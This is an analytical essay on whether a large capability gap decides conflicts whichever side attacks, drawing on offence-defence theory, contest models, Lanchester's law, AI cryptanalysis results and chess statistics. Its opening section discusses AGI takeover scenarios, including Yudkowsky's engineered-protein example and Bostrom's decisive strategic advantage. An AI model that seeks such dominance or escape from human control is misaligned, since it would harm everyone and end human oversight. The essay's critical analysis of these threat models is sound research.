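# Does a large capability gap decide a conflict whichever side attacks?

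## The claim and the terms it uses

In most conflicts, such as wars, burglaries and computer intrusions, an attacker tries to change how things stand and a defender tries to keep them as they are. People who study security have long asked which job is easier. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence think the answer matters little when the two sides are very unequal. They argue that a side far more intelligent or far better equipped than its opponent wins whether it attacks or defends. Similarly, in chess, moving first gives White an advantage between equal players, but a grandmaster beats a beginner with either colour.

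The capability gap is the difference in skill, intelligence or technology between two opponents, apart from how many resources each has. A role advantage is the benefit a side gets from attacking or from defending when the two sides are otherwise equal. A material handicap is a shortage of resources that one side starts with, such as fewer troops, fewer computers or, in chess, missing pieces. The grandmaster in the example has a huge capability gap in their favor, at worst a small role disadvantage, and no material handicap, but many of the conflicts people worry about are less clear-cut.

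### Three versions of the claim

"The stronger side wins whichever side attacks" can mean several things, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

- The modest version: a larger gap improves the stronger side's chances both when it attacks and when it defends.
- The favourite version: beyond some size of gap, the stronger side is more likely than not to win in both roles.
- The near-certainty version: beyond some size of gap, the stronger side is almost sure to win in both roles, even with far fewer resources than its opponent.

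The modest version is close to a definition of skill, since an ability that never raised its owner's chances of success would hardly count as skill. We can conclude very little from it about who will win, because each gain in skill can improve an attacker's chances and still leave the defender more likely to win. A burglar who practises, for example, will open more locks than before but may still fail at most of them.

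The favourite version requires a crossing point, a gap at which extra skill makes up for having the worse of the two roles. The near-certainty version also requires the stronger side's chances to keep rising towards 100% as the gap grows, instead of levelling off at 70 or 80%, even when that side has a material handicap. The conclusion that resistance to a much more intelligent opponent would be hopeless depends on this second version. The story of the grandmaster and the beginner doesn't support it, because both players start with sixteen pieces, so neither has a material handicap.

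Most of the disagreement is about the words "beyond some size". If the required gap is larger than any that will ever exist between two real opponents, the claim may be true but useless. So it is better to ask how large a gap outweighs a given advantage of role or resources, and whether there are conflicts in which no gap is enough.

### The offence-defence balance

The idea that technology can favour attack or defence comes from the study of international security. In its best-known version, which the political scientist Robert Jervis published in 1978, offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. Jervis split the idea into two questions. The first is how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether a state, with the forces that already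 exist, does better to strike first or to wait. In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann built on the first question by defining the offence-defence balance as the ratio of the cost of a successful attack to the cost of stopping it, for a given conflict and aim.

Suppose a country must spend three dollars to take a province for every dollar its neighbour spends on holding it. The balance is then 3 to 1 in favour of defence. That ratio applies only to taking that province, and it might be quite different for conquering the whole country or just wrecking its power stations. The defender can also be the side that invaded. Once German troops had dug in on French soil in the First World War, Britain and France had to attack to drive them out, so the strength of the defence helped Germany.

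The 3-to-1 figure also assumes that the two sides are equally competent. A crude way to model a capability gap is to assume that one side gets ten times as much out of every dollar. To take the province, that side now needs to spend 30 cents for each dollar its neighbour spends, instead of three dollars. To hold a province of its own, it needs a little over 3 cents, because the neighbour must now outspend it thirty to one. With equal budgets, it wins whether it attacks or defends, so the balance no longer affects who wins, which is consistent with the claim.

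But if the more capable side has only a tenth of its neighbour's budget, it can still hold its own province comfortably but can no longer take the other one, so the outcome again depends on who attacks. Raising the capability gap from tenfold to a hundredfold shifts the range of budgets where this happens from roughly 3–30% of the neighbour's budget to roughly 0.3–3%. In this simple model, the top of that range is always nine times the bottom, however large the gap. Real skill may not multiply resources so neatly, and with some weapons it probably makes very little difference.

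### Attack, intelligence and resources as separate questions

Eli Tyre works through these distinctions in the online essay *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Tyre examines an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, that nobody can defeat a hostile superintelligence, so somebody has to stop anyone from switching one on. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, gets proteins back by post, and persuades somebody to mix them, which produces microscopic weapons that kill everyone at once. Tyre noticed that this example combines several properties: attack beats defence, cleverness beats resources, and the weapon costs only a few hundred dollars to make. A conflict could easily have one of these properties without the others.

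Jervis asked whether a conflict favours the attacker. For Tyre, whether it favours the more intelligent side or the side with more resources depends on the exchange rate between intelligence and resources. If two AIs with a "smartness" of 100 and 150 fight each other with fleets of drones, the number of extra drones the less intelligent AI needs to make the fight even depends on what aerial combat is like as well as on the two AIs. In some contests a small advantage in intelligence makes up for an enormous shortage of material, while in others the side with more resources reliably wins even against a more intelligent opponent. Tyre adds that the rate presumably changes with the level of intelligence, so the same 50-point advantage might make up for a shortage of many drones at one level and few at another.

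Tyre puts intelligence and resources at the two ends of one scale. Their separate effects also matter, because a contest can reward both, only one, or neither. Buying more tickets improves a player's chances in a lottery, but being clever doesn't. Ordinary chess rewards skill, and a rich player can't buy extra pieces. A low exchange rate between intelligence and drones might mean that intelligence helps little in the air or that drones help a great deal. These two explanations would lead to different predictions about what happens when one side gets much smarter.

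Whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage is independent of both. According to Tyre, nuclear weapons strongly favour attack because a country can do little about a launch except threaten to retaliate. But any attacker with the weapons has that advantage, however intelligent it is. So knowing that a technology favours attack isn't enough to tell whether the more intelligent side will win. The claim about capability gaps is that when the gap is large, a side's intelligence affects the outcome far more than whether it attacks or defends.

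Fighting also requires a minimum of resources. Tyre points out that nuclear weapons need scarce uranium and a long, difficult development programme, and gives this as one reason governments have managed to limit their spread. This minimum also limits what a capability gap can do. An exchange rate between intelligence and resources applies only above it, so a brilliant actor with no uranium still can't build a nuclear bomb.

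### Putting a number on the gap

In games the capability gap has a measure. The Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength from which one can compute the expected score between two players. Count a win as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If the stronger player's rating exceeds the weaker player's by d points, then for the stronger player

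expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

At d = 0 this gives 50%, at 200 points 76%, at 400 points about 91%, and at 800 points 99%. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Only differences count, so a rating of 2000 is meaningful only in comparison with other ratings. The expected score is not quite the chance of winning, because a draw counts as half a win. A player who wins half the games and draws the rest scores 75%, the same as one who wins three quarters of them and loses the rest.

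FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, uses a fixed table in its rating regulations, which gives the stronger player an expected score of 92% at a 400-point gap. An older FIDE handbook describes the formula as a close approximation to its tables. Above a 735-point gap, however, the table rounds the stronger player's expected score up to 100%, where the formula still gives the weaker player a little over 1%.

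We can use a scale like this to calculate the lead that each version of the claim requires. If the better role is worth 100 rating points, a figure chosen only for easy arithmetic, the stronger player is the favourite even in the worse role once their lead passes 100 points. An expected score of 99% in that role takes a lead of about 900 points, nine times as large. A material handicap for the stronger player would raise the required lead further.

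The formula can't serve as evidence for near-certainty, though, because near-certainty is built into it. As d grows, the expected score approaches 100%, whatever the role is worth. People's results may not follow the curve that far out. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, reports a count by the chess statistician Jeff Sonas of games played between January 2022 and April 2023. Players rated 2600 to 2799 played 199 games against opponents rated below 2000, mostly club players rather than beginners, and scored 192 points, or 96.5%. The smallest possible gap in that group is just over 600 points, for which the formula already gives 97%, and many of the gaps must have been larger. Seven dropped points are too few to prove much about the shape of the curve, but they do show that elite players occasionally fail to beat opponents rated far below them.

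Outside games there is no agreed scale of this kind. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's arguments about superintelligence, objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way. Without a scale, nobody can check a claim that a given lead was "sufficient".

### Decisive strategic advantage

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages that would enable its holder to achieve "complete world domination". *Don't Fear the Reaper* restates his central proposition as roughly that once a system is intelligent enough compared with all the others, it holds such an advantage and controls the future of the world. This is the near-certainty version of the claim, applied to the whole world.

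The phrase "and other advantages" means that a decisive strategic advantage need not come from a capability gap. A country could dominate its rivals because it had ten times as many factories, even if its engineers were no better. Even a wide capability gap might also be far from enough for domination.

Later writers have defined "decisive strategic advantage" more or less strictly. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents, which makes the question of who attacks irrelevant by definition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) requires that the holder be able to get its preferred outcomes indefinitely. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale sets a less demanding test, which an actor passes if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while its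 own development continues. pimpale also requires a plausible political will to use the advantage, arguing that a weapon its owner would never use, even in retaliation, can hardly be decisive. By that standard, one actor could have a decisive strategic advantage while another with an identical arsenal did not.

### Who relies on the claim and who disputes it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has put the claim about as strongly as anyone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes his prediction that those who have superintelligence will "wield complete dominance over those who don't". In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) cite him and Dan Hendrycks, among others, for what they call the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to neutralise its rivals' defences easily and then hold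 an unassailable position, so they expect the gap to be decisive in both attack and defence. People who expect AI to escape human control, including Yudkowsky, tend to assume an equally decisive gap, but with the AI itself on the winning side. Amadori and colleagues also describe a broad group who think AI will take over much human work without enabling any one actor to prevail over all the rest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that a lead in AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage as readily as supporters of a race believe. It cites Ding and Dafoe, who think it rather unlikely that states can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. The computer scientist Ernest Davis questions an earlier step in the argument. In a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in the online discussion *Superintelligence 8*, he criticises the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring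 a correspondingly large gain in power.

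## What mathematical models of conflict imply

Davis doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The standard models of conflict have a parameter for how much a gain in capability adds to power, and its value can be used to calculate how large a gap the stronger side needs to win. Nobody knows that value for a real war or cyberattack, so the models can't settle the question alone. They mainly help identify which facts about a conflict determine whether a large capability gap decides it, whichever side attacks.

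### From effort to a chance of winning

A contest success function is a formula that turns the two sides' efforts into a probability that one of them wins. Economists use these functions to study conflicts in which, as in *The attack‐and‐defense conflict with the gun‐and‐butter dilemma* (2025), people have to divide limited resources between fighting and consumption. A common version is

attacker's chance = A^m / (A^m + k·D^m)

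Here A is the attacker's effective effort and D is the defender's. Effective effort includes skill, so a team ten times as capable as its opponent has ten times the effective effort on the same budget.

If k and m are both 1, the contest is a raffle in which each unit of effort earns one ticket. An attacker who matches the defender's effort has a 50% chance of winning, and one who makes twice the effort wins two times in three. The defender's role advantage is k. With k = 3, each of the defender's tickets counts three times, so an attacker making equal effort wins only 25% of the time. A k below 1 means that attack has the advantage. The exponent m sets how strongly capability affects the result. When m is 2, doubling a side's effort quadruples its tickets. When m is 0.5, doubling effort gives 1.4 times as many tickets, and when m is 0, effort makes no difference.

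Now suppose the budgets are equal and one side is g times as capable as the other. If the stronger side attacks, its chance is g^m / (g^m + k), which is more than half when g^m is larger than k. If it defends, its chance is k·g^m / (k·g^m + 1), which is more than half when g^m is larger than 1/k. So it is the favourite in both roles only if g^m exceeds k, or 1/k where attack has the advantage. The results for k = 3 are:

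| m | Tenfold gap, stronger side attacks | Tenfold gap, stronger side defends | Gap needed to be favourite as attacker | Gap needed for 99% as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 99.7% | 1.7 | 17 |
| 1 | 77% | 97% | 3 | 297 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 90% | 9 | about 88,000 |

With m = 2 and a tenfold capability gap, it hardly matters which side attacks. With m = 0.5 and the same gap, the stronger side has a 90% chance of winning when it defends but only slightly better than even odds when it attacks. The last column is the relevant one for the claim that a large gap makes victory nearly certain. Turning the favourite into a near-certain winner takes a gap ten times as large when m = 2 and almost ten thousand times as large when m = 0.5.

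The fourth column also gives the offence-defence balance measured in money, which is how many times the defender's spending an equally skilled attacker would need for an even chance. At equal budgets, the stronger side is therefore the favourite whether it attacks or defends, once the capability gap is larger than this balance (or its inverse, where attack is cheaper). If skill simply multiplies resources, a side with a smaller budget needs a proportionally larger gap. With a tenth of the defender's budget, the attacker in the top row needs a gap of 17 instead of 1.7.

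The Elo formula has the same form, since equal steps in rating multiply the odds by equal amounts. On that scale, k = 3 is about 191 points, ignoring draws. By construction, both formulas make the stronger side nearly certain to win once the gap is large enough, as long as m is above zero.

### When both sides grow stronger

Another assumption built into the formula is that only the ratio of the two efforts matters, so nothing changes if both sides double their spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object to the same assumption in older definitions of the balance. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, it doesn't follow that $6 million would beat $2 million. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can walk round it, but a wall twice as long may stop the attack completely. They suggest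 that France's Maginot Line is a real case. It didn't cover the Belgian border, probably in large part because of the cost, and Germany's plan in 1940 took advantage of the gap.

They therefore use a more general contest success function, F(A, D), which can depend on the level of spending as well as the ratio, and build two simple models. In the first, an army tries to break through a front with a fixed number of points. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker masses its troops at a few points. Only a limited number of troops can be useful at one point, and the attacker needs some multiple of the defender's local strength to get through.

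Garfinkel and Dafoe plot the case of ten points and a required local ratio of 2 to 1, with one unit of troops defined as the most a single point can hold. Under their formula, when each side has one unit, the attacker puts everything at one point, meets a tenth of a unit there, and gets 0.8 units through. The attacker gets 1.2 units through when each side has two or three units, 0.8 when each has four, and none when each has five. Growth in both armies therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

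The same formula implies that a large enough defence can stop any number of attackers, though an advantage in quality can still overcome it. Once the defender has five units, even a thousand attacking units would fail, because there is no room for the extra attackers at any point. But if better weapons or tactics cut the local ratio the attacker needs from 2:1 to 1:1, an attacking army of five units gets half of its troops through.

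The second model is about zero-days, which are software flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Both sides search the same system, and each finds a random share of its flaws. The defender fixes the flaws it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. The expected number of usable flaws is the number the attacker finds times the share the defender misses. In a system with ten flaws, if both sides find one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If both find five, it can expect 2.5, and if both find all ten, it has none.

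Garfinkel and Dafoe trace the pattern to conditions that the two models share. A fully covered point has to be safe, and the defender has to be able to cover every point if it spends enough. Below that level of spending, there must be gaps the attacker can use, and getting through anywhere must count as a success. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, since interceptors get in each other's way long before they could cover every point. Suppose each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting its target and the defender fires two at every missile. On average, 2.5 of ten missiles get through, and 25 of a hundred, so growth on both sides keeps favouring the attacker. Interceptors with a 90% chance would reduce the 25 to an average of one, but if the attacker needs only one missile to get through, it still succeeds 63% of the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe think full coverage is more plausible,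 though far from certain, for swarms of drones, which can hover and take on several opponents in turn.

A capability gap of the same size can have different effects depending on how capable both sides are, which complicates the claim that a large gap decides a conflict whichever side attacks. For example, in a system with 100 flaws, a defender might be three times as good at finding them as the attacker. If the defender finds 30 and the attacker finds 10, the attacker can expect to have seven usable flaws. If the defender finds 90 and the attacker finds 30, the attacker can expect to have three.

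### A hundred flaws

In an illustrative example with invented numbers, a program has 100 flaws. A strong defender has a 90% chance of finding each one, and a weak attacker has a 30% chance. The attacker wins if it finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed. If the two search independently, the attacker finds three such flaws on average, which may be plenty.

If the two searches are independent, each flaw has a 3% chance of being usable, because the attacker finds 30% of flaws and the defender misses 10%. The chance that none of the hundred is usable is 0.97^100, or just under 5%, so the weak attacker gets in about 95% of the time. The defender would have to find nearly 98% of the flaws to cut the attacker's chance to 50%, and 99.8% to cut it to 5%.

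If the strong side attacks and the weak side defends instead, about 63 flaws are usable. So in this contest the strong side wins easily as the attacker but usually loses as the defender, even though it is three times as good at the only skill involved.

Suppose instead that the defender finds every flaw the attacker finds, plus 60 others. The gap in success rates is still 90% to 30%, but the attacker's chance of finding a flaw the defender missed falls from 95% to zero because the overlap between the two searches has changed.

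Researchers have long disagreed about how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws in practice. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, which would make defensive searching nearly pointless. They also suggest that highly optimised automated tools may find the same flaws more often than people do, which their analysis shows would help the defender. Two sides using the same AI model would probably overlap more than two human teams, though a weak model with an unusual method could still find a flaw that a strong one had missed.

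The example also simplifies by assuming that an attacker needs only one usable flaw. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that some well-known attacks required several at once. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, used four zero-days in Windows. If the attacker in the example needs any four usable flaws, its chance of success falls from 95% to 35%. But real systems keep changing, and Murphy and Stone note that even security fixes can introduce new flaws, so a defender that has found every flaw today may not have found them all next month. The mathematics of overlap is irrelevant to the many organisations that, as they also stress, hardly invest in defence at all.

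### Numbers against quality

In the first formula, a side with a tenth of the budget could make up for it with ten times the skill. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published one of the oldest models of combat in a 1916 book on aircraft in warfare. In his model, a side needs much more skill to make up for the same shortage of resources.

Suppose two forces shoot at each other, with x soldiers on the first side and y on the second. Each soldier on the first side disables enemies at a rate of a per minute, and each soldier on the second at a rate of b. The second side loses a·x soldiers a minute and the first loses b·y. A larger force does more damage and has more soldiers left to fight in the next minute, so its advantage compounds. The quantity a·x² − b·y² stays constant during the fight, and if it is positive the first side wins. A side's fighting strength is therefore the effectiveness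 of each soldier times the square of the number of soldiers, which is Lanchester's square law.

If 1,000 soldiers fight 100 equally effective ones, the larger force wins with 995 left. The fight would be even only if each of the 100 were 100 times as effective as an enemy soldier. Tyre's exchange rate between intelligence and drones would be this steep if the drones could all fire at one another.

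The defender's advantage makes things worse for an outnumbered attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention a longstanding rule of thumb that attackers need three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. If that means three times the numbers, the square law implies that cover and preparation make each defender nine times as effective as an attacker. A side with a tenth of its opponent's numbers then needs about 11 times its opponent's quality to defend successfully, and 900 times to attack successfully.

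The square law does not apply when soldiers fight one against one, as in a narrow pass, because the larger force can't use all its soldiers at once. Strength is then quality times numbers, and by the same rule of thumb the outnumbered side needs a quality advantage of a little over 3 to defend and 30 to attack. Under the square law it would need 900 to attack, and a clever commander has some choice about which kind of fight takes place. Commanders can also gain by dividing the enemy. Under the square law, 1,000 soldiers who fight an equally good army of 1,000 one half at a time beat both halves and have about 707 left. The ability to arrange this is part of what people mean by superior intelligence in war, so a capability gap can also affect the outcome by changing how many soldiers face each other at once.

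### Two balances for each pair of rivals

The models discussed so far give each conflict a single advantage for either attacking or defending. According to a 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct, each pair of rivals has two offence-defence balances, one for each possible attacker. In its example, Countryland would have to spend three times as much as mountainous Nationplace to seize half of Nationplace's territory. Nationplace, which has built its forces for attack, could seize half of the exposed Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would need to spend to stop it. The ratios of attacker-to-defender spending are 3 to 1 and 1 to 6, and multiplying them gives a compound balance of 1 to 2, which favours attack.

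Nationplace, the stronger side, has the advantage whether it attacks or defends, as the claim about capability gaps would predict. But its advantage is twice as large when it attacks as when it defends. Countryland is at a disadvantage either way, though a smaller one when it attacks. If war seems likely, each has a reason to strike first.

A capability gap that helps equally in attack and defence has no effect on the compound balance. In the example of the provinces, attack took three times the resources of defence. With a tenfold gap, the balance was 0.3 to 1 when the stronger side attacked and 30 to 1 when its rival did. The compound balance is the product of the two, 9 to 1 in favour of defence, the same as before the gap opened. So even where the gap decides who would win, the compound balance can still affect whether anybody attacks. A weak state that expects to lose either way may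 prefer to lose slowly behind fortifications or to gamble on a first strike, depending on that balance.

The essay also gives a reason not to treat capability as one number. Good defences at home do not help a country disarm a rival whose defences are even better. An actor may be far ahead in attack but barely ahead in defence, in which case there are two capability gaps of different sizes.

### Near a performance ceiling

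A gap can also close when the leaders reach a performance ceiling, a level of play or technology beyond which further skill no longer improves the result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. As computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, everybody can afford better models. Normally the leaders improve too and stay ahead, but at a ceiling they stop improving while the others catch up.

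In the contest formula, the role advantage matters more as a rival catches up with a leader whose capability has reached a ceiling. Suppose k is 3, m is 2 and capability can't rise above 100. A leader at 100 attacking a rival at 10 wins 97% of the time. The leader's chance falls to 57% when the rival reaches 50, and below half once the rival passes about 58. It is 29% when the rival is at 90 and 25% at 100, the same as for any attacker with no lead.

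Pilz and colleagues are more concerned with the opposite case, in which the leader defends and attack has the advantage. If that advantage is also threefold, the percentages are the same. They write that when performance is near a ceiling, the offence-defence balance may be "particularly decisive", because the leader may have little or no performance advantage. The leader may still have more computers, and could run more copies of its model or run them faster, but that is an advantage in resources. They add that in some fields, such as biotechnology, even a lead in performance might not be enough. For example, a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

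In some contests, a tiny lead is very valuable. In algorithmic trading, for example, a marginally faster trader can take most of the profit. The formula represents such contests with a very large m. With m = 20, a 6% lead outweighs k = 3. Even in a field close to its ceiling, a lead can therefore be valuable, provided that the contest depends on which side is better and not on whether each side is good enough.

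### Encryption and the limits of computing power

In encryption, k is enormous. A 128-bit key is one of 2^128 possible keys, about 3.4 × 10^38. The defender uses the key once to encrypt a message, while an attacker with no better method has to try keys until one works. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds very little to the defender's.

No plausible gap in computing power would matter here. A billion is about 2^30, so an attacker with a billion times more computing power removes about 30 bits from the search, leaving 98. A billion machines, each testing a trillion keys a second, would need about 11 billion years to try every key. The defender can cancel the billionfold advantage by adding 30 bits to the key.

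A better method is a different threat because it can remove the search instead of speeding it up. SIKE was a candidate for a new American encryption standard, meant to resist even quantum computers. Researchers broke it completely in an hour on a laptop. Before that, anyone estimating k for SIKE would have wrongly arrived at an astronomical number. The interesting question is therefore whether a much more intelligent attacker can find such methods.

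### What AI found in cryptography in 2026

In 2026, AI systems found better methods, including some for attacking designs that experts had studied for years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two rounds of expert review. The company's model Claude Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and about $100,000 worth of computing to find a hidden symmetry in the scheme. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, this reduced the number of steps needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38. This 26-bit reduction helps an attacker as much as having 67 million times more computers.

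In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) calls HAWK-256 a toy version. He estimates that the attack reduces HAWK-512's security from 128 bits to at most 108, which leaves the attack impractical. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and doubling the key size restores its security but removes much of the scheme's appeal.

The same model had much less effect on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles data in ten rounds when it uses a 128-bit key, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds. The model made the best attack of its kind on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. But the attack requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, and it does not work on the full cipher. The model also cut an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of another cipher, LEA, from 2^86 steps to under an hour on a desktop computer, but it did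 not break the full version.

Aumasson thinks the failure to find anything stronger against AES may be the more significant result. Schemes like HAWK rest on clean mathematical structure, which an attacker can reason about. The designers of ciphers like AES try to leave no structure or pattern, and researchers have spent thousands of hours looking for any that remains. He expects language models will not break any established scheme. Anthropic is less sure. It points out that within a year its models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had overlooked, and it warns against assuming that progress will stop there. Aumasson's argument about structure seems to me a strong explanation of the 2026 results, but the evidence that these ciphers are strong is empirical and comes mostly from human attackers.

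Weaker designs have fared worse. On CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks released in July, five AI models each broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to 12 full-strength ones (The Hacker News, 2026). In August, *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) described AI agents that found failures in eight published constructions, including an electronic voting protocol. In each case, the attacker didn't have to solve the hard mathematical problem on which the construction relied, because what the designers had built on top of it leaked.

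The most dramatic results of the year have had the least practical effect. In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption that certain logic puzzles take exponentially long to solve in the worst case. The computer scientist Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm differs from trying every possibility only for puzzles with at least 2^131071 variables, far more than any computer could store.

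On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM, a standard that now protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). ML-KEM uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its lattices have extra algebraic structure that makes them more efficient, and the attack exploits that structure. The attack has an advantage only when the degree, one measure of the structure's size, is extremely large, but the standards fix the degree at 1,024 or less (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

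*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a new panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimates that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions of the current standards. That is much worse than previously known attacks. Anthropic found no improvement for ordinary computers and none against lattices without the extra structure. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether the improvements will make it work against the sizes in use.

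If they do, defenders can switch to longer keys or a different scheme, and CIRG advises them to design systems that make switching quick. Switching protects future messages, but an attacker who has already recorded older messages can read them once the old method is broken.

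## Chess and other games that start with equal forces

The size of the role advantage was an assumption in the contest formula, but people can measure it in chess. Both sides start with the same sixteen pieces, one side moves first, and databases hold the results of millions of games.

### What the first move is worth

Most estimates put White's advantage between 15 and 45 rating points. Wilson (2014), in *1.e4*, an analysis for the chess news site ChessBase, used an online database's figures on how far White's results exceed what the players' ratings predict. When both players were rated at least 2200, roughly master level, White scored as if rated 38 points higher. The advantage grew to about 45 points at 2600 and then shrank slightly among the very best. Wilson attributes the growth to better players making fewer random blunders, which lets a small edge show up more clearly in the results,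 and the decline to players above 2700 being good enough to hold the draw with Black.

*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) reports a smaller advantage for White in a larger and more recent dataset of 3.9 million tournament games from 2015 to 2023. Its estimates for the years before the pandemic imply that White scores 52.5% when both players are rated 1700 and 54% when both are rated 2300, which is worth about 17 and 28 rating points. The estimates may differ because the two databases contain different kinds of games.

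*Most Swiss-system tournaments are unfair* (Csató, 2024) studied the FIDE Grand Swiss, an elite 11-round event in which half the players get White six times and the other half five. The extra White game improved a player's final result as much as 33 additional rating points would have. This figure covers a whole tournament, so it isn't directly comparable with Wilson's. In game points, the extra White was worth 0.27, with a 95% range from about 0.1 to 0.43. A 40-point advantage per game would predict 0.11, which is only just within that range.

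Forty points is therefore a fairly generous round number for the first move. The Elo formula then gives these expected scores for the stronger player:

| Stronger player's lead | Score with White | Score with Black |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 44% |
| 40 | 61% | 50% |
| 100 | 69% | 59% |
| 200 | 80% | 72% |
| 400 | 93% | 89% |
| 800 | 99.2% | 98.8% |

In chess, an ordinary gap in skill outweighs the advantage of playing White. A player rated more than 40 points above the opponent is the favourite with either colour. With a 400-point lead, switching colours changes the expected score by only about four percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 between equal players.

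Wilson found that White's advantage is larger when White is also the stronger player, perhaps because Black then has to defend a slightly worse position against someone who is good at exploiting it. The table leaves this out, because it adds a fixed value for the first move to the lead. Its formula also overestimates the stronger player's score with both colours. In Ben-Moshe and Genesove's pre-pandemic estimates, a player with a 200-point lead, in a game where the two ratings average 2000, scored about 73% with White and 67% or 68% with Black, so the stronger player is still clearly the favourite with either colour.

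### Moving first is a weak stand-in for attacking

Both players attack and defend in every game of chess, often on different parts of the board at once. The first move gives White some initiative in the opening, and Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) write in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* that top players tend to press with White and defend with Black while looking for a counterattack. But attacking early can leave a player worse off. In the King's Gambit, White offers a pawn on the second move to attack quickly. When AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, played this opening from both sides, Black came out with a substantial advantage.

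A player who has to win is a closer analogy to an attacker. A defending army succeeds if it keeps the province it holds, so a draw should count as a success for the defender. Ben-Moshe and Genesove's estimates allow a rough calculation. Between players both rated 2300, White won 34% of games before the pandemic, Black won 26%, and 40% were draws. An attacker with White would therefore succeed 34% of the time and one with Black 26%. White normally scores 54% in such games, counting a draw as half a win. Having to win is therefore about as large a handicap for an attacker with White as giving up 140 rating points, and it matters far more than who moves first.

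Even so, a 200-point rating lead was enough to overcome White's advantage. When the two ratings averaged 2300, the stronger player won 62% of games with White and avoided defeat in 89%. With Black, the figures were 53% and 85%. The stronger player was therefore the favourite both as an attacker who had to win and as a defender who only had to avoid losing, though success as an attacker was far from certain. A draw also earned these players half a point, and they would presumably have played differently if it had been worth nothing to one of them.

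### Games the weaker side can draw

If the defender can always force a draw, an attacker that has to win will fail however clever it is. In noughts and crosses, for example, a child who has learned the right replies can draw against any opponent.

Checkers also ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, though people need far more skill to secure that draw. The game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. Jonathan Schaeffer's team announced the result in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), after dozens of computers had worked on the problem almost continuously since 1989. Even a computer with the complete solution can win only if its opponent makes a losing mistake, according to ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers* (2007).

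Nobody has solved chess, but most experts believe it is also a draw, partly because a small advantage is often not enough to win. A player in a worse position can sometimes force a draw by repeating the same position three times, for example by checking endlessly, or by reaching stalemate, where the side to move has no legal move but isn't in check. When Tomašev and colleagues had AlphaZero play a version of chess in which forcing stalemate wins, it drew fewer games than in normal chess.

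Another reason is that draws become more common as play improves. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75% of the games in the first world championship match, in 1886, had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. In Ben-Moshe and Genesove's data, equal players drew 27% of their games when rated 1700 and 40% when rated 2300. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess and its implications* (Qi, 2026) puts the draw rate at up to 65–75% for elite players and 95% for the top engines, but gives no source for either figure.

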